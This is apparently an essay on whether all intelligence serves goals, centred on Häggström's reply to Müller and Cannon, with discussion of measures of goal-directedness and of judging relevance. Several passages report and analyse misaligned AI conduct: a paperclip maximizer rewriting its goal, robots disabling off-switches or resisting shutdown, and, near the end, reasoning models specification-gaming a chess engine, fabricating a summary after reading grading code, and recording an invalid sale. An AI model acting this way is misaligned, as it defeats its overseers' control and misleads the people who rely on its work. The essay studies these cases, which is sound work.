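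- **Refuse to change its goal.** The kidnapper will smash the maximizer to pieces and destroy every paperclip it comes across.
- **Adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal.** The kidnapper will make a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, and maintain it while the two of them preserve ecosystems elsewhere.

The maximizer works out that rewriting its goal will lead to more paperclips, so it does. From then on it cares about ecosystems, but it made the change for the sake of paperclips.

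A different estimate of the odds could reverse the decision. Suppose that the maximizer would make 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips if left alone, and that it trusts the offer but thinks the threat might be a bluff. The expected number of paperclips from refusing is 10<sup>20</sup> multiplied by the chance of a bluff. If that chance is above one in a thousand, refusing is expected to produce more paperclips than accepting, so the maximizer should keep its goal.

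The maximizer's choice may also depend on which decision theory it follows. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would bring about, and under evidential decision theory, by what it would be evidence for. Häggström says that his example works under both. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly with blackmail in mind. The idea is that an agent known never to give in gives blackmailers no reason to threaten it. But a maximizer that refused for this reason would also be acting for the sake of paperclips, so the example would still support his view of intelligence.

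Häggström had examined other such strategic exceptions with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis holds that more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence in *every* environment, while the weak thesis requires only that *some* environment allows each combination. The kidnapping is a problem only for the strong thesis.

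The example is a problem for Müller and Cannon, who held that instrumental intelligence lacks reflection on goals. The maximizer reflects on its final goal, revises it and acts on the new one, yet all its reasoning is about how to get more paperclips. So an agent can do all of this with instrumental intelligence alone.

The maximizer example shows that reflection on final goals can be instrumental, so Müller and Cannon need to describe the skill they have in mind more specifically. It doesn't show that all such reflection is instrumental. Their person brought up to count grains of sand is supposed to ask whether counting sand is worthwhile, not which goal would lead to the most counted sand, whereas the maximizer never asks whether its goal is worthwhile.

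### The challenge

Häggström then moves from the paperclip maximizer to intelligence in general. He says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that is not "in service of one goal or another". Until someone gives clear counterexamples, he thinks it makes sense to view all intelligence as instrumental. He therefore rejects the first part of his three-part summary of Müller and Cannon, the claim that general intelligence includes cognitive skills that don't count as instrumental.

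Häggström's argument is a challenge, not a proof. The paperclip examples concern one imagined agent with unusually simple wants, so they can't establish that every cognitive skill in every agent serves a goal, and Häggström doesn't say they can. He says he can't think of an exception, and proposes what to believe until someone finds one.

The proposal has some merit. Nobody could prove a claim about all intelligence by checking cognitive skills one at a time, but a single clear exception would refute it. Similarly, a zoologist who has never seen a mammal with feathers can reasonably assume that there aren't any, and anyone who disagrees can disprove this by finding one.

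However, a long search by many people supports the zoologist's assumption, whereas Häggström considers only ethical reasoning in any detail, because that is where Müller and Cannon look for counterexamples. His failure to think of others is only weak evidence that there are none. The challenge also depends on what "in service of" means. If a skill meets that condition merely because it could be useful for some goal that some agent might have, it is hard to see how any skill could fail to meet it.

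Müller placed the burden on defenders of the standard argument. The two demands are compatible, because someone who asserts that a non-instrumental skill exists should be able to describe one, and someone who relies on a premise should be able to support it. Häggström's default view gives the premise some support, but only until someone finds a good counterexample.

### Which thoughts could AlphaGo+++ have?

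Müller and Cannon did offer as candidates the ethical thoughts that, as they understand the standard argument, would not be accessible to their imagined Go player, AlphaGo+++. Häggström replies that "accessible" can mean two things. A proposition is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true.

Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to AlphaGo+++. People can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, and a superintelligence has all the meaningful cognitive capabilities that people have. If Müller and Cannon object that the AI couldn't even entertain such thoughts, Häggström thinks they are wrong about what the standard argument implies.

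To explain strong accessibility, he adds his own example, the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent would be *less* likely to reach this conclusion, because it is false and intelligence includes the ability to avoid accepting falsehoods. So if a proposition is false, an AI may fail to accept it because the AI is too intelligent to do so.

He then argues that two of the ethical thoughts are false from AlphaGo+++'s point of view. The first is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. AlphaGo+++'s only goal is to win at Go, so negative utility means fewer wins. "Everything else being equal" keeps the number of wins fixed, so the utility of killing all humans is exactly zero. The second is that keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, everything else being equal. The number of wins is again the same either way, so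 neither is better.

Häggström doesn't go through the rest of the list, but his method applies to most of it. AlphaGo+++ would accept the factual claim that world domination involves suppressing people, but it would deny that some things are more important than its winning at Go. It would agree that stabbing people hurts them, but not that it should therefore avoid stabbing them. The thought "I am responsible for my actions" is harder to classify because it isn't obviously about better and worse outcomes.

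The comparison with green cheese is weaker than it looks. People who disagree about whether the moon is made of cheese contradict each other, but AlphaGo+++ doesn't contradict a person who says that killing all humans has negative utility, because they mean different things by "negative utility". They are like two people facing in opposite directions who disagree about whether the station is on the left. The dispute is also partly about whether "better" always means better for some agent's goal. Müller and Cannon think that goals can be better or worse, and Müller explained on LessWrong that by "overall utility" they had meant pleasure and pain, as Jeremy Bentham did.

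Häggström anticipates this complaint and gives a second answer that doesn't depend on his reading of the words. Suppose we define negative utility without mentioning the AI's goal, for instance as a fall in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. AlphaGo+++ could conclude that killing all humans would have negative utility in this sense and still do it, because its goal is to win at Go, not to increase the world's total pleasure. He makes the same point with a definition that counts violations of the Ten Commandments.

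This is the better of his two answers. On this answer, the AI can understand ethics as well as anyone, so nobody has to draw an arbitrary line between thoughts it can and can't have. Müller and Cannon would then have to explain why understanding ethics would change what the AI wants. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, can give this answer too. When Cannon presented the paper on LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a commenter who was "very much a moral realist" granted that a superintelligence could probably have most of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts, but pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about combinations of intelligence and *goals*, not of intelligence and beliefs about ethics.

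Another commenter tried to put human readers in AlphaGo+++'s position. In the commenter's story, you learn with certainty that everyone you know is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. If white wins a Go game in the simulation, the prisoners go free, and if black wins, they are tortured forever. You would bribe or kill any number of simulated people to help white win, and you would find it absurd to suggest that anything else mattered more. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison isn't exact, since you would be acting for the prisoners, whereas AlphaGo+++ cares about Go for its own sake. The story was only meant to put someone with ordinary human desires in the right frame of mind.

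If AlphaGo+++ can understand the whole list and still care only about Go, its single-mindedness needn't be a failure of intelligence. Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may even be a symptom of confusion. People lack clear insight into what they ultimately want, so they try one life goal after another and others can easily influence them. The paperclip maximizer has a clear goal and isn't distracted from it. Häggström's closest human comparison to it is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

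He offers little evidence for this beyond everyday experience and literature, so it is best taken as an alternative explanation of why people change their goals. But it does undercut one quick argument for Müller and Cannon's view, that reconsidering goals must be a higher form of intelligence because humans do it and Go programs don't.

### Have Müller or Cannon replied?

Neither Müller nor Cannon seems to have published a reply. They knew Häggström's views, since they thanked him for comments on drafts of their paper, and he thanked Müller for input on his own.

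Both have restated their position since. In a talk in January 2022, four months after the date on Häggström's draft, Müller presented the original argument again and called the ability to reflect on goals "normative metacognition". In a later handbook chapter on the philosophy of AI, he cites the paper with Cannon and repeats that general intelligence involves reflecting on which goals one should pursue. He writes that it also involves reflecting on which goals are relevant now, such as food or shelter. Häggström could answer that people choose between food and shelter in order to stay alive. Müller doesn't mention Häggström in the slides or the chapter.

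Cannon argues in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that the usual definitions of intelligence cover solving a problem but not defining it. An AI that can only solve problems might solve climate change by getting rid of humans, because it has not understood what the problem really was. The ability to define a problem is a possible counterexample from outside ethics to Häggström's view that all intelligence is instrumental, though Cannon doesn't mention him either.

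## What would count as a cognitive skill that serves no goal?

Häggström challenges his critics to name a part of intelligence that is not "in service of" some goal, but he doesn't say what that phrase means. Suppose a woman crossing a park glances at two strangers playing chess and sees that white can win in three moves. She doesn't care who wins, so her skill gets her nothing she wants at that moment. It could still count as serving a goal because she could use it to win her own games, because she may have learned it for that purpose, or because a win in three moves is only worth spotting given that the aim of chess is checkmate.

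### Four readings of "serves a goal"

Neither Häggström nor Müller and Cannon separate these possibilities, but there are at least four.

- **Usable.** Some agent could use the skill to reach some goal. A man who can say any word backwards may never need to, but he could win a bet with it.
- **Used.** The agent that has the skill uses it to get something it wants. A shopper adds up prices in her head to check that she has enough cash.
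- **Selected.** The agent has the skill because it helped to reach goals in the past. People see faces in electrical sockets, which does nothing for them, but the ability to spot faces quickly presumably spread because it helped their ancestors.
- **Governed.** A goal fixes what doing it well means. Checkmate makes one chess move better than another, even for a passer-by with no stake in the game.

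If "serves a goal" means only that some agent could use the skill to achieve a goal, the thesis that all intelligence is instrumental is nearly impossible to refute, because we can always imagine an agent that gets paid for exercising the skill. Even a skill with no outward effect would count if an agent wanted to exercise it for its own sake. But we learn very little about intelligence from this, because ordinary objects such as bricks can also be used to achieve goals.

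If "serves a goal" means *is used* for a goal, the thesis that every cognitive skill serves one is a substantive claim and could easily be false. People get tunes stuck in their heads and do sums they don't need to do. A defender can reply that they must have wanted to, but this is a good answer only if there is some evidence of the want besides the fact that they did the sum.

The *selected* reading is plausible for broad abilities such as memory, but much less so for specific ones. The ability to prove theorems about infinite sets is unlikely to have helped anyone's ancestors have more children, so it is probably a by-product of other skills. The reading also concerns only where a skill came from, not what it does now. Müller and Cannon could agree that people evolved the ability to reflect on their goals because it was useful, and still deny that a person who reflects today is looking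 for a means to anything.

The *governed* reading is the hardest to assess. Anything we call a skill can be done well or badly, so it must have some standard. If every standard counts as a goal, the thesis is true by definition. If a goal has to be something that somebody wants, a skill with a standard that nobody wants to meet would be a counterexample.

### Everything maximizes something

All four readings also depend on what a goal is. If any utility function will do, we can find a goal for any behavior whatsoever:

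1. Write down the complete history that the behavior produces, and call it h\*.
2. Define a utility function U that gives 1 to h\* and 0 to every other history.
3. The behavior leads to h\*, so it scores 1. Nothing can score more than 1, so the behavior is optimal.

A stone lies on a garden path for an hour. Its history, h\*, is "lies still for 60 minutes", so U(h\*) = 1. A history in which it rolls away after 12 minutes gets 0. The stone gets the highest possible score by doing nothing, so it perfectly maximizes expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes the same point about every object in the universe.

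If chance affects what happens, the same behavior could lead to several histories, so the recipe needs a small change. U can instead give 1 at each step where the system does what it would in fact do in that situation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) mention an even simpler option in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A function that gives 0 to everything is consistent with any behavior, because all behaviors tie for best.

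Saying that every skill helps to maximize some utility function does not defend Häggström's view, because blunders do that too. A chess player who carelessly gives away her queen maximizes the function that assigns 1 to losing in exactly that way. If we choose the utility function to fit whatever happened, every means counts as effective, and finding effective means takes no skill.

### Do coherence arguments help?

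Researchers have also debated what the same result implies for advanced AI. Coherence arguments are meant to show that, whatever an agent cares about, it does best to assign consistent numerical values to those things and maximize the expected total. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. After three trades they have the tea they started with and are three pennies poorer. A very capable agent should avoid such losses, so we might expect it to look like a maximizer of expected utility, and perhaps therefore to pursue goals.

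Rohin Shah objected to the last step. He pointed out that even a creature that just twitches is maximizing some utility function, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts. If twitching isn't goal-directed, then maximizing a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agreed with him but found the issue more complex than he had suggested. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior.

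People disagree about how much this matters. The title of the first AI Impacts piece states the opposing view, that coherence arguments still imply a *force* towards goal-directed behavior. Training could be one source of this force, because developers usually reward a system for the outcomes it brings about, and a system that trades in circles or twitches will collect less reward. But this explanation relies on how people train AI, whereas Shah's objection was that coherence alone isn't enough.

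*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants Shah's point that anything can be modeled as a maximizer, but argues that if modeling something that way is a good idea, its behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modeling it. Modeling the stone this way is not a good idea, because we have to know what the stone will do before we can write down its utility function.

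### Which goals are real enough to count?

To avoid the trivial result, we need to restrict what counts as a goal. Researchers have tried requiring that goals be simple, causally affect what the system does, or help predict its behavior. Each restriction has led to a way of measuring or detecting goal-directedness.

A short goal can sometimes replace a very long description of behavior. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is brief and predicts a lot. A simple goal isn't enough by itself. A stone could be given the goal "stay put", but "it doesn't move" is just as simple, so the goal adds nothing. The paper puts a thermostat on the borderline because describing it as a device that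 reacts to cold is about as complex as describing it as an agent that wants a certain temperature.

They compare the two kinds of description with Bayes' rule, starting from even odds:

**P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)**

Orseau and colleagues compared how well two descriptions fit a system's behavior. The agent description is a mixture of goal-seeking models, the device description is a mixture of simple reactive models, and whichever gives the observed behavior a higher probability fits better. They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the comparison favored the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the comparison favored the agent description by about 900 to one. The agent description also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach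 a balloon it could have reached in 36, so a system can be bad at pursuing a goal and still count as having one.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the ideal size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues worry that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method is based only on what a system actually does.

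In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, with a 0.9 chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. Heading right therefore gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, compared with 0.3 for heading left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will adapt by heading left. That change is good evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

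**Maximum-entropy goal-directedness.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn that idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. In slightly simplified notation:

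**MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]**

- π is the system's actual behavior, expressed as the probability of each action in each situation.
- U is the utility function we suspect it of maximizing.
- π′ is a model of an agent that pursues U. There is one for each level of success, and each is as random as it can be while achieving that level. "Max" means that we use the model that predicts best.
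- d is the action taken, s is what the system observed beforehand, and n is the number of actions available.
- Σ adds up the decisions, and E takes the average over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

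The stone can do only one thing, so n = 1 and its score is 0. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by leaving out those actions and measuring only goals over outcomes in the world. They acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on which variables we choose, and that a low score may only mean we left out the variable that the system's goal concerns.

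### Does having a goal depend on the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think these choices can't be eliminated, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well a system fits the model we bring to it. One of their arguments is that a goal can be specified more or less finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three.

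Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other arguments are weaker. They point out that if there is no cheese, a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviors are then *equally* directed at the cheese, which is true, but only because none of them is directed at it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks don't encode goals directly, but it may only show that goals are hard to detect from raw weights. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a language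 model's internal activity as it navigated a grid, recovering a rough map that included the model's position and the square it was supposed to reach. This map doesn't prove that reaching the square was the model's goal, and the researchers agree that there is still no established method for attributing goals.

Abel and colleagues go further than Rajcic and Søgaard and argue that agency is relative to a frame of reference, though not a frame in Müller and Cannon's sense. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be pursuing the goal of doing so. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also doubts that we can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

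In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They propose that, regardless of the observer, a system is an agent only if its own past activity changes the rules by which it processes information. A thermostat fails this condition even if it adjusts its threshold. The condition may rule out some things that only look like agents, but Kagan and colleagues don't claim that everything that meets it is an agent, and it doesn't identify an agent's goals.

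If goals depend on the observer, neither Häggström nor his critics could say whether every skill serves a goal regardless of who is observing. They could still compare explanations once they had agreed on the system, the possible goals and the outcomes to measure. In the mouse example, they could test whether "it wants cheese" predicts the mouse's behavior better than random guessing.

### Whose goal is it?

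A thermostat keeps a room warm, but by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reward, which no longer adapt once training is over.

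A goal can have several possible owners. A satnav's designers may want to sell satnavs, while the driver wants to get to the airport. The device computes the same route either way, and it is doubtful whether it wants anything. Müller would call its target an "as-if" goal. Natural selection is even less clearly the owner of a goal. Harms writes in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the most basic difference between evolution and AI developers is that evolution "wasn't trying" to do anything. It is a figure of speech to say that evolution gave people good memories so that they would have more children, and people often use their memories for unrelated purposes. Similarly, developers may train an AI system to make accurate predictions without the system wanting to make them.

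Häggström's phrase "one goal or another" doesn't specify whose goal. If anyone's goal counts, a calculator's arithmetic serves a goal because it helps accountants achieve theirs. But instrumental intelligence concerns the *agent's* goals, so a defender of the thesis needs to show that the skill serves those. A designer's or user's goal can explain why the skill exists without the skill serving any goal of the agent's.

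Arghal and colleagues report a case where it is unclear whose goal a skill serves. They told the model to reach a particular square, and in some grids it needed a key to open a door on the way. It reached the square every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67 percent of the time and reached the target slightly less often than in matching grids with no key. Picking up keys was probably useful in much of what the model had learned from, but it didn't help with the goal the model had been given. Perhaps the model had some goal of its own involving keys, but a habit seems more likely.

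### Success without intelligence

Some objections to the instrumental view don't depend on finding a skill that serves no goal. Xin Guan, in the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, argues that performing well is neither necessary nor sufficient for being intelligent. In one example, Mary knows nothing about investment and keeps her house because she loves it, but prices in her neighborhood soar and her wealth grows faster than a talented entrepreneur's. In another, Peter doesn't know Pythagoras's theorem, so when asked for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4 centimeters, he carefully draws the triangle and measures it. This is far slower than using the theorem, but it is a clever idea.

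These cases make it hard to say how much success intelligence requires, because a standard low enough to include Peter may be too low to exclude Mary. An obvious reply is to judge people over many tasks, as Legg and Hutter do, since Mary is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. Guan answers by comparing instinct with learning. Adam avoids some poisonous mushrooms because they disgust him, whereas Betty avoids them because she remembers that they may be dangerous. They do equally well, but only Betty shows the kind of learning that Guan thinks intelligence requires.

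These are good reasons not to equate intelligence with success. Bodily differences are another, because a surgeon who breaks a wrist can achieve less than before but is no less intelligent. But none of this refutes Häggström. Peter draws the triangle to answer a question, and Betty remembers the mushrooms to avoid being poisoned. Their intelligence serves their goals, even if we can't measure it by results alone.

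### The test

A counterexample to Häggström has to be a skill that the agent could perform well or badly, and performing it well has to take intelligence. Twitching doesn't qualify. It also has to be goal-free in a sense that could have turned out otherwise. That excludes *usable*, since no skill could fail to be usable. A skill's origins don't settle the matter either, so a candidate may have evolved, or come from training, because it was useful. The two remaining readings each provide a test:

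- **Used.** The agent exercises the skill without using it for any goal that we have independent reason to think it has. If we change what the agent wants, or what the skill would get it, the agent goes on exercising the skill just as well.
- **Governed.** What counts as doing it well doesn't depend on anything the agent wants, or on a goal built into the activity, like checkmate in chess.

Someone who defends the view that all intelligence is instrumental might explain an apparent counterexample by proposing a hidden goal, such as curiosity. The defender then has to say what else we would observe, besides that behavior, if the agent had that goal. For example, we should be able to satisfy the agent's curiosity and see whether the behavior stops.

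A cognitive skill that serves no goal is at least conceivable. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes a formal "Bayesian reasoner" that takes in information and draws conclusions about something it can't observe, but never acts or pursues a goal. This leaves open whether any real system is like that. The chess skill of the woman in the park doesn't qualify. She wanted nothing from that particular game, but she may well use the same skill to win one of her own tomorrow, and it counts as a skill only because the aim of chess is checkmate.

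## Does judging what is relevant go beyond pursuing a goal?

Müller and Cannon base their case on ethics and on a more ordinary skill, working out what is relevant to a problem. They suspect that an AI with enough of this skill to be dangerous could also question its goals. If judging relevance served no goal, that would refute Häggström's view, whatever we think about ethics.

### The frame problem

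The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when researchers were trying to make computers reason about actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. If a program has rules only for how painting affects color and how moving affects position, it can work out that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because nothing in those rules rules out a change of color when an object is moved.

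A program could be given a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, such as an object's color when it is moved or its position when it is painted, but with M actions and N properties it would need almost M × N such rules. A household robot with 100 actions, tracking 500 properties, would need nearly 50,000. Logicians have since found compact ways to express that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, so this technical version of the problem is more or less solved.

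Philosophers took up a wider version of this problem. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew as much as a person couldn't go through all its beliefs every time it moved an arm. It should check only the relevant ones, but relevance depends on what it is doing. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that part of the shelf is now clear.

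Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress in judging relevance, because a robot has to recognize its situation to know what is relevant, but has to pick out relevant features to recognize its situation. Jerry Fodor thought that anything a mind knows might turn out to be relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that doesn't explain how anyone realizes they should be thinking about bananas and mandolins.

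So judging relevance is difficult, and doing it well plausibly takes intelligence. But the cup example fits poorly with the idea of a skill that serves no goal, because the clear shelf is relevant only to a robot with cleaning to do. A footprint can be relevant to whether the butler is guilty even if nobody cares, but that kind of relevance concerns evidence and belief, while Müller and Cannon are concerned with what an agent should take into account when it acts.

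### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon illustrate the skill they have in mind by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier has to think about how to carry out orders well, but the problem of fighting and staying alive stays roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. What matters changes as the battle does, and she has to decide which goals to pursue now. She may even realize that she should withdraw and lose the battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that calling both tasks "problem solving" misses this difference.

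The difference is real, but both people are pursuing goals. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, much as the commuter gives up the 8:15 train because he wants to get to work. She has changed an instrumental goal. Whether the war is worth winning is a different kind of question, and the example doesn't show that being good at changing instrumental goals makes her likely to ask it.

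Müller and Cannon infer that judging what is relevant might go beyond pursuing a goal, so the line between thinking about electricity and doubting the value of chess looks arbitrary to them. To answer them, a defender of the standard argument has to show that the line is based on a principle.

### What the chess robot would notice

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible, and derives everything it would do outside the game from that goal. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

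More exactly, we can call a consideration relevant if taking it into account could lead the robot to a choice with higher expected utility. Suppose the robot plans to play 1,000 games and wins nine in ten, but there is a 20 percent chance that someone will unplug it before it starts. Securing its power supply would remove that danger but take as long as playing 50 games.

- Ignore the power supply: 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 720 expected wins
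- Secure it first: 950 × 0.9 = 855 expected wins

Thinking about electricity is worth 135 wins to the robot, and thinking about the color of the curtains is worth none. The value of wondering whether chess is worthwhile would normally be slightly negative, since it takes time and the robot would still judge any answer by the games it expected to win.

This gives a principled reason for drawing the line there. The robot's goal determines how far it looks, and it would go to the far side of the galaxy if there were more computing power there. The robot also recognizes that its goals are relevant, but as something to protect. Omohundro expects it to resist if someone tries to make it care about checkers as well, which is another case of goal integrity.

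The principle fits the robot well because the robot has only one goal, but people have many. Suppose the general looks beyond the battlefield for food supplies and finds a starving village. She wants to win, but she also cares about the villagers, so she may wonder whether winning is worth the harm to them. A robot whose only goal was to win the war could learn the same facts and see the village as a source of labor. When people take a wider view, they often find something else they value, which may be why it seems natural to Müller and Cannon that a wider view would lead an AI to question its goals. But that depends on what other goals the AI has, at least as much as on how wide its view is.

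### Who supplies the wider frame?

Stuart Russell makes Omohundro's point with a robot that has to fetch coffee. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," he writes, so a machine with this goal has a reason to disable its off-switch. In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a small mathematical model. The agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, but the agent can press a button that switches off the human. With a 1 in 100 chance that the human acts, the agent gets the coffee with probability 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the best policy is to press it, even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct.

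The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing people is risky because they may retaliate. Russell answered that pressing the button is optimal in the model as he had defined it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself. That is a good point about safety, but it fits the instrumental account very well, because survival matters to the robot only while its goal requires it.

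However, Russell put the human and the button into the model. The agent chooses the best action from a list that already includes the alarming one, so it never has to discover that off-switches matter. The model shows that a goal can give an agent a reason to care about something outside its task, but not how the agent would come to think of it, which is what the frame problem is about.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a similar objection to Omohundro. A chess program searches only the moves its designers have defined, and its goal has no meaning outside them, so extra computing power would never lead it to rob a bank. Giving it a wider range of actions to search would beg the question. For example, it would be unsurprising if a military drone that could already identify and kill people killed its opponent after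 being taught chess.

This objection seems right about ordinary chess programs. But it concerns what those programs can do, and isn't evidence that finding new options serves anything other than a goal. It would matter more if machines could never find options that nobody had listed for them.

### Relevance for living things

Cannon's later paper gives a reason to think that machines lack something when it comes to judging relevance. In Russell's example, the task determines what is relevant. Cannon argues instead that relevance depends on what kind of being the agent is. He draws on enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that treats a mind as something a living creature does as part of keeping itself alive.

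His basic case is a single cell. A cell makes its own parts, and it falls apart if it stops. It must let some substances in and get rid of others, and these count as food or waste because of what they do to the cell. So the cell has a standard for what matters that nobody had to specify. By contrast, people maintain a machine, and its designers supply its standard.

Cannon argues from this that beings of a similar kind should have similar values, because what an entity values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on the kind of being it is. He concludes that to give AI human values, we should make it as much like a human as possible, with a body, natural and social surroundings, tools that extend its reach, and a precarious existence it has to maintain. He grants that this guarantees nothing, since people are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten them all.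 It might also make matters worse in one respect, because an AI that had to keep itself alive would have the drive for self-protection that worried Omohundro.

Cannon's account doesn't supply a skill that serves no goal, though he may be right that intelligence involves more than solving the problems other people set. The cell's goal is to stay alive, rather than one given to it by a designer. It sorts food from waste for that purpose, and sorting them well means sorting them in a way that keeps it alive.

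In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that no algorithm can fully do what organisms do when they judge relevance. An algorithm needs a well-defined set of possibilities to search, but nobody can list in advance everything in the world that might matter. Choosing which possibilities to search would itself be a search problem, and so on without end. Yet they too tie relevance to goals. They write that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them, and that a being that wanted nothing couldn't find anything relevant. If they are right, their argument supports Häggström's view as well as doubts that machines will become generally intelligent.

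They allow that a program can mimic the judgment of relevance, and say only that an algorithm can't deal with problems its rules don't cover "explicitly or implicitly". This claim is hard to test, because almost anything a program did could count as implicit in its rules. As for the argument about risk, a program that mimicked the judgment well might be just as dangerous as one that really made it.

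Machines can already judge some kinds of relevance quite well. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) used the same theory of relevance to design a system that answers questions about large collections of documents. One test question asked whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and while he was there. In the novel, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. Identifying the dead man takes both documents. The system summarizes what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each one in light of the other summaries, and connects the two on this second reading. It found all 13 victims, while all nine rival systems missed the deaths on the ship. On two standard tests, it beat the best rival by about 20 and 8 percentage points. But Theologitis and colleagues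 chose the question, and the system judged only what was relevant to answering it.

### Models that look beyond the task

AI systems also find ways around the intended limits of a task. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that when reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) were told to beat a chess engine, they sometimes altered the game instead of playing better.

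Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for similar behavior in eight settings. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model has information showing that a program will check only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to summarize an article that wasn't there, it read the grading code, found that only the format mattered, and made up a summary. In another setting, a model one step short of its sales quota can reach it by recording an invalid sale.

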